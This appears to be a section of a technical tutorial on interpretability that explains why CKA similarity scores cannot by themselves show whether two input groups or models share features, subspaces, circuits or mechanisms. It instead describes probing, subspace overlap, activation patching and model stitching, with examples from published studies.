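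In the earlier study of abstract rules in two vocabularies, probe transfer and CKA supported the same conclusion. If a probe transferred successfully despite a low CKA score, that would be direct evidence against the claim that the network uses different features for the two groups, at least for the property the researcher tested.

### Different subspaces

Rotating either group's representations does not change linear CKA, so the score cannot show whether the groups share directions. In the example with money and people, both groups occupied exactly the same two-dimensional subspace, but the score was only 0.20.

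A direct test compares the k largest principal components of each group. Let U_A and U_B be matrices whose columns are those components, each of length 1. Then

overlap = ‖U_A'U_B‖² / k

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. For random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, it averages k/d, which is about 0.002 for ten components in 4,096 dimensions. Unlike the covariance similarity described earlier, it gives all k components equal weight.

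This measure needs a within-group baseline as much as CKA does, because 50 prompts give only a rough estimate of a group's principal components. If two halves of the arithmetic problems overlap by 0.35, an overlap of 0.30 between the arithmetic problems and the dilemmas is weak evidence that the two groups use different subspaces. Chun and colleagues' monkey recordings showed that too few inputs can make groups look different when they are not.

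Overlap also does not measure how one group's activations relate to the other's. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied this relationship by giving models the same content with two different instructions. In one experiment, they gave language models 1,920 short stories with a question about either the story's topic or its emotion. In another, they gave vision-language models 1,000 photographs and asked either whether each showed people or how many it showed. Across six models and six datasets, they recorded every layer's activation at the last prompt token.

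They then looked for a single map, the same for every story or image, that would turn the activations under the first instruction into those under the second. They started with the simplest kind and allowed more freedom at each step:

1. Add a constant vector.
2. Also rotate or reflect the activations and scale them uniformly.
3. Scale each axis by a different amount after the rotation.
4. Apply any linear map and add a constant (an affine map).
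5. Apply a small nonlinear network.

The maps were fitted on some of the stories or images and tested on others. Adding a constant vector explained the largest share of the change in activations, followed by the affine step and then rotation with uniform scaling. Separate scaling and the nonlinear network added the least.

Linear CKA is unaffected by the first two steps, so it would miss much of what the instruction did. The remaining steps can lower the score, but affine maps nearly recovered the geometry that the second instruction called for, such as stories grouped by emotion. Two sets of activations can therefore differ in geometry even though a fixed linear map turns one almost entirely into the other. It would then be wrong to conclude that the model has built unrelated representations.

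The researcher can fit the same maps if both groups use the same stories, as in the earlier design where each story ends with either an arithmetic or a moral question. She needs many more than 50 stories, though, because with 4,096 dimensions a linear map can fit almost any 50 pairs perfectly. She should therefore judge the map only by its performance on new stories.

### Different circuits

Every prompt passes through the same weights, so "different circuits" can only mean that different heads and neurons affect the answers in the two groups. Residual stream activations don't show which heads and neurons those are. Each layer adds to the stream, so a difference that first appears in layer 3 can still lower CKA in layer 20, even if the layers in between process both groups the same way.

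A single circuit can also produce different geometry from different inputs. Suppose the same circuit adds two numbers in both groups. If the sums are 10, 20 and 90 in the arithmetic problems and 50, 10 and 60 in the matching dilemmas, the circuit's outputs will be arranged differently in the two groups even though the computation is the same.

The best-known example of a shared computation with different geometry comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and update an internal state at each step. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) trained 2,880 of these networks on each of three tasks. The networks spanned four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random seeds.

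In one task, each network received three inputs that were occasionally 1 or −1, and it had to remember the last such value of each. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' geometry using SVCCA, a variant of canonical correlation analysis that first discards the small principal components. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar results.

They then compared the networks' fixed points, which are states that a network stays in, or nearly stays in, while its input is constant. A typical network stored the eight combinations of three values as eight stable fixed points. It also had unstable fixed points, which directed its state towards the right stable one when an input changed. They represented each network as a graph, with a node for every fixed point and edges showing where the network went after a small push. These graphs were very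 similar across all the architectures. On a second task, generating a sine wave of a given frequency, the networks again varied in geometry but shared dynamics.

The results were less clear for the third task, in which networks had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. Their fixed points clustered by activation function but not strongly by architecture. The simplest architecture added up the signal along one direction, while the more complex ones used many. Similar geometry was also poor evidence of similar function in this task, because some untrained networks were geometrically closer to a trained network than another trained network with a different activation function was.

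The agreement in fixed points depends partly on the level of description. A network that stores eight combinations in stable states must have at least eight stable states, so some of the agreement follows from the task. The graphs also omit distances by design, and the comparison excluded the networks with an unusual number of fixed points (fewer than 10%). A researcher interested in individual neurons could reasonably say that the networks solve the task differently. But a researcher who used CKA to judge whether the networks share dynamics would have reached the wrong conclusion.

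Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a network affect its output. They replace some of the activations in one run with those from another and measure how the output changes. In each model, Usama and Chang patched the five layers where the system prompt had lowered CKA most and, separately, the five where it had lowered CKA least. They used activations from a run without the system prompt and measured the change in the share of output lines that looked like code, using ten coding queries per model.

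In 16 of 17 models, patching the low-CKA layers had a larger effect than patching the high-CKA layers, by more than 0.01. In the three largest models, patching the low-CKA layers changed the measure by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the high-CKA layers. The exception was SmolLM2-1.7B, which had very few layers below the CKA threshold.

These results show that the changes in low-CKA layers matter for the output, but the size of the changes and the depth of the layers could also contribute to the contrast. Prompts that lowered CKA in more layers also changed the activations by a larger amount, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 within each model, so patching the low-CKA layers was probably a bigger intervention. Depth may matter because CKA fell most steeply near the end of the network in many of the models. Later layers can still pick up the instruction from the system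 prompt's own tokens after a patch to an early layer, but they have little opportunity to do so after a patch to a late one. Comparing layers of similar depth, with changes of equal size, would separate these explanations.

This experiment can identify layers but not circuits, however well it is run. To compare circuits across groups, the researcher could patch one attention head at a time and record the effect on the answer. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this would give 1,024 effects for each group. If the effects for two halves of the arithmetic problems correlate at 0.80, and those for arithmetic problems and dilemmas correlate at 0.75, the model uses nearly the same heads for both groups. A cross-group correlation of 0.10 would be good evidence of different circuits.

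### No common mechanism

A mechanism can control the model's answers in both groups and still barely affect CKA. Take the design in which each story has two arithmetic and two moral questions, and suppose all four are yes-or-no questions with the same answer. In both groups, the model's answer depends on a single direction in activation space. It answers yes if the activation lies on the positive side and no if on the negative side.

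Suppose this direction has an eigenvalue of 1 in each group, and that ten other components, each with an eigenvalue of 10, represent the content of the stories. The content components arrange the stories identically under both arithmetic questions, and identically under both moral questions, but the arithmetic and moral arrangements are unrelated. Both baselines are then 1. With many stories, the cross-group score is

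1 / (10 × 10² + 1²) = 1/1,001

or about 0.001. (With only 50 stories, the researcher would need debiased CKA to see a value this low.) The direction that determines every answer has 1% of the variance and adds 0.001 to the score. The score would also be 0.001 if the two groups used different directions for their answers, so CKA cannot distinguish a shared mechanism from two separate ones.

Other measures based on variance can miss the shared direction too. If the content components of the two groups lay in separate subspaces, covariance similarity would also be 0.001. The overlap of the 11 largest components would be 1/11, or 0.09, well above the 0.003 expected for random subspaces. But that overlap wouldn't show that the shared direction affects the answers.

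Arditi and colleagues' finding about refusal, mentioned earlier, suggests that such a direction is plausible in real models.

Patching across groups can reveal a shared mechanism. A researcher takes an arithmetic prompt that the model answers with no, and replaces its activation's component along the candidate direction with the component from a moral prompt that the model answers with yes. If the answer changes to yes, the direction affects the answer in the same way in both groups. The test needs two controls. One takes the replacement from another arithmetic prompt answered with yes, which shows how well patching can work, and the other makes a change of equal size in a random direction. Suppose the answer changes in 90% of cases with replacements from arithmetic prompts, 85% with replacements from moral prompts, and 3% with random changes. The groups would then share the mechanism almost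 completely, despite a CKA score of 0.001.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran an experiment of this kind for instructions. They ran a model under the first instruction and replaced the activation at the last prompt token in one layer with a version mapped to imitate the second instruction. Then they checked whether the model's output addressed the second question and whether it was correct. Adding a constant vector, which CKA ignores, changed the behavior substantially. Each further step brought it closer to that under the second instruction.

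Their experiment also shows why a failed patch is weak evidence against a shared mechanism. For comparison, they inserted the real activation from the second instruction, and even this did not reproduce every effect of that instruction, because the other tokens in the prompt still came from the first one. If patching from dilemmas to arithmetic problems fails, the researcher should check that patching between arithmetic problems works before concluding that the mechanism is not shared.

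One successful patch across groups refutes the claim that the groups share no mechanism, but failed patches rule out shared mechanisms only in the components tested. In a language model, the claim is almost certainly false anyway, because arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas both require the model to combine word pieces, follow grammar and produce English. A researcher should instead test whether the groups share a particular mechanism, such as the one that selects a yes-or-no answer.

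### Comparing two models by stitching

When comparing models instead of groups of inputs, researchers can test function more directly by stitching. They run inputs through the early layers of one model, pass the activations to the later layers of another, and measure how much performance drops. A small trained layer usually translates between the two models.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, applied this to versions of BERT. Other researchers had trained 100 copies of one pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences. On misleading sentence pairs that shared many words, some copies used the sentence structure and did relatively well, while others relied on the shared words and failed. Brown and colleagues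 took the ten best and ten worst copies on this misleading test and stitched together every pair of these 20 copies without a translating layer, which gave 90 comparisons within the two groups and 100 between them.

Stitching at early layers barely lowered accuracy. When the first model supplied more than 75% of the layers, stitching across groups lowered accuracy considerably, while stitching within groups still had almost no effect. Brown and colleagues conclude that the copies develop similar features at first and diverge only in their last layers. This conclusion depends on the within-group comparisons, which show that stitching itself does not cause the drop.

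CKA also distinguished the two groups in the later layers, which is evidence that it can detect functional differences. The paper's text says that CKA in those layers was higher between the groups than within them. But the paper defines higher CKA as greater similarity, so this fits the conclusion only if the figure shows a distance or the sentence is an error.

Stitching can reveal asymmetries between models that CKA cannot, because CKA gives the same score whichever model comes first. Brown and colleagues also used a trained linear layer to stitch together small language models with different activation functions (GeLU or SoLU). At every layer, passing activations from a SoLU model to a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. They suggest that the GeLU activations contain more useful information.

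The baseline was each model stitched to itself. The linear layer then only had to copy its input, so any increase in loss came from imperfect training. SoLU models were easier to stitch to themselves than GeLU models, but stitching a SoLU model and a GeLU model together, in either order, did worse than stitching either model to itself. Imperfect training therefore cannot explain all of the increase in loss between different models.

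Stitching adds nothing when comparing two groups of prompts in one model, because both groups already pass through the same later layers. The closest equivalent to stitching is patching activations across groups.

### High similarity does not show sameness

A high CKA score also does not show that a network processes two groups of inputs in the same way. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) constructs two tasks with identical representations, so the CKA between them is 1. It then compares the tasks by Fisher alignment at the output layer, which measures whether their predictions are sensitive to the same weights. The alignment is 0 between the two tasks and 1 between each task and itself. CKA is 1 in both cases, so the alignment cannot be calculated from the CKA score alone.

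*Contravariance Theory* proves that a near-perfect CKA score guarantees a close match between the two representations after rotation and scaling, at least on the inputs in the sample. This match is between the activations and doesn't cover what later layers do with them.

The study of system prompts shows the gap in real models, since probes identified a prompt's category with 97.8% accuracy although CKA never fell below 0.88. Usama and Chang also prove a result that helps to explain this. If E is the change in the centred activations X, then for small changes

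1 − CKA ≤ about 2‖E‖² / ‖X'X‖

The effect on the score is at most proportional to the square of the change. If the participation ratio is 4 and the change is a tenth of the size of X, CKA falls by no more than about 0.04. It would stay above the 0.95 threshold, so the layer would count as unmodified. The change could still alter the model's answer if later layers are sensitive to it.

Usama and Chang trained each probe on samples from 100 queries and 19 system prompts, using five-fold cross-validation. If the folds split the samples at random, every system prompt appears in both the training and the test data. A probe could then succeed by recognising the 19 individual prompts, without finding anything that the safety prompts have in common. Training on some prompts from each category and testing on the others would test whether a probe transfers to new prompts.

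They draw a stronger conclusion from high similarity when they compare restrictive safety instructions with a permissive one, "You have no restrictions". They correlated the CKA scores for the two kinds of instruction across layers. The correlation averaged 0.997 over 14 models and was 0.998 in two larger ones. They conclude that both kinds of instruction engage identical computational pathways.

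The correlation shows only that CKA rises and falls at the same layers. Two instructions could change the same layers by similar amounts in opposite directions, and the correlation would still be high. The probes can't rule this out, because the permissive instruction was one of the four prompts in the safety category, so they weren't trained to distinguish it from the restrictive ones. A probe trained to separate the two kinds of instruction would show whether the model represents them differently. Patching activations from one to the other would show whether any difference affects what the model refuses.

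### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does CKA supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant geometry differs more between groups than within them | Cross-group score below both baselines, with valid pairing and an interval for each gap | Yes, for the prompts and layers tested |
| The groups use different features | Probes that work within each group but do not transfer, after centring each group | No. Unequal variances or distorted distances can lower the score |
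| The groups occupy different subspaces | Lower subspace overlap across groups than between halves of one group | No. Rotation does not affect the score |
| The groups use different circuits | Patching effects of heads and neurons that agree within groups but not across them | No. One circuit can produce different geometry from different inputs |
| The groups do not share a particular mechanism | Patches that work within each group but fail across groups | No. A small shared component can control the answers |
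| Two models have interchangeable representations | Stitching across models that costs no more than stitching a model to itself | No. The score ignores what later layers can use |
| The model processes both groups in the same way | Successful probe transfer and patching across groups, and similar patching effects | No. A high score is compatible with different uses of the same geometry |
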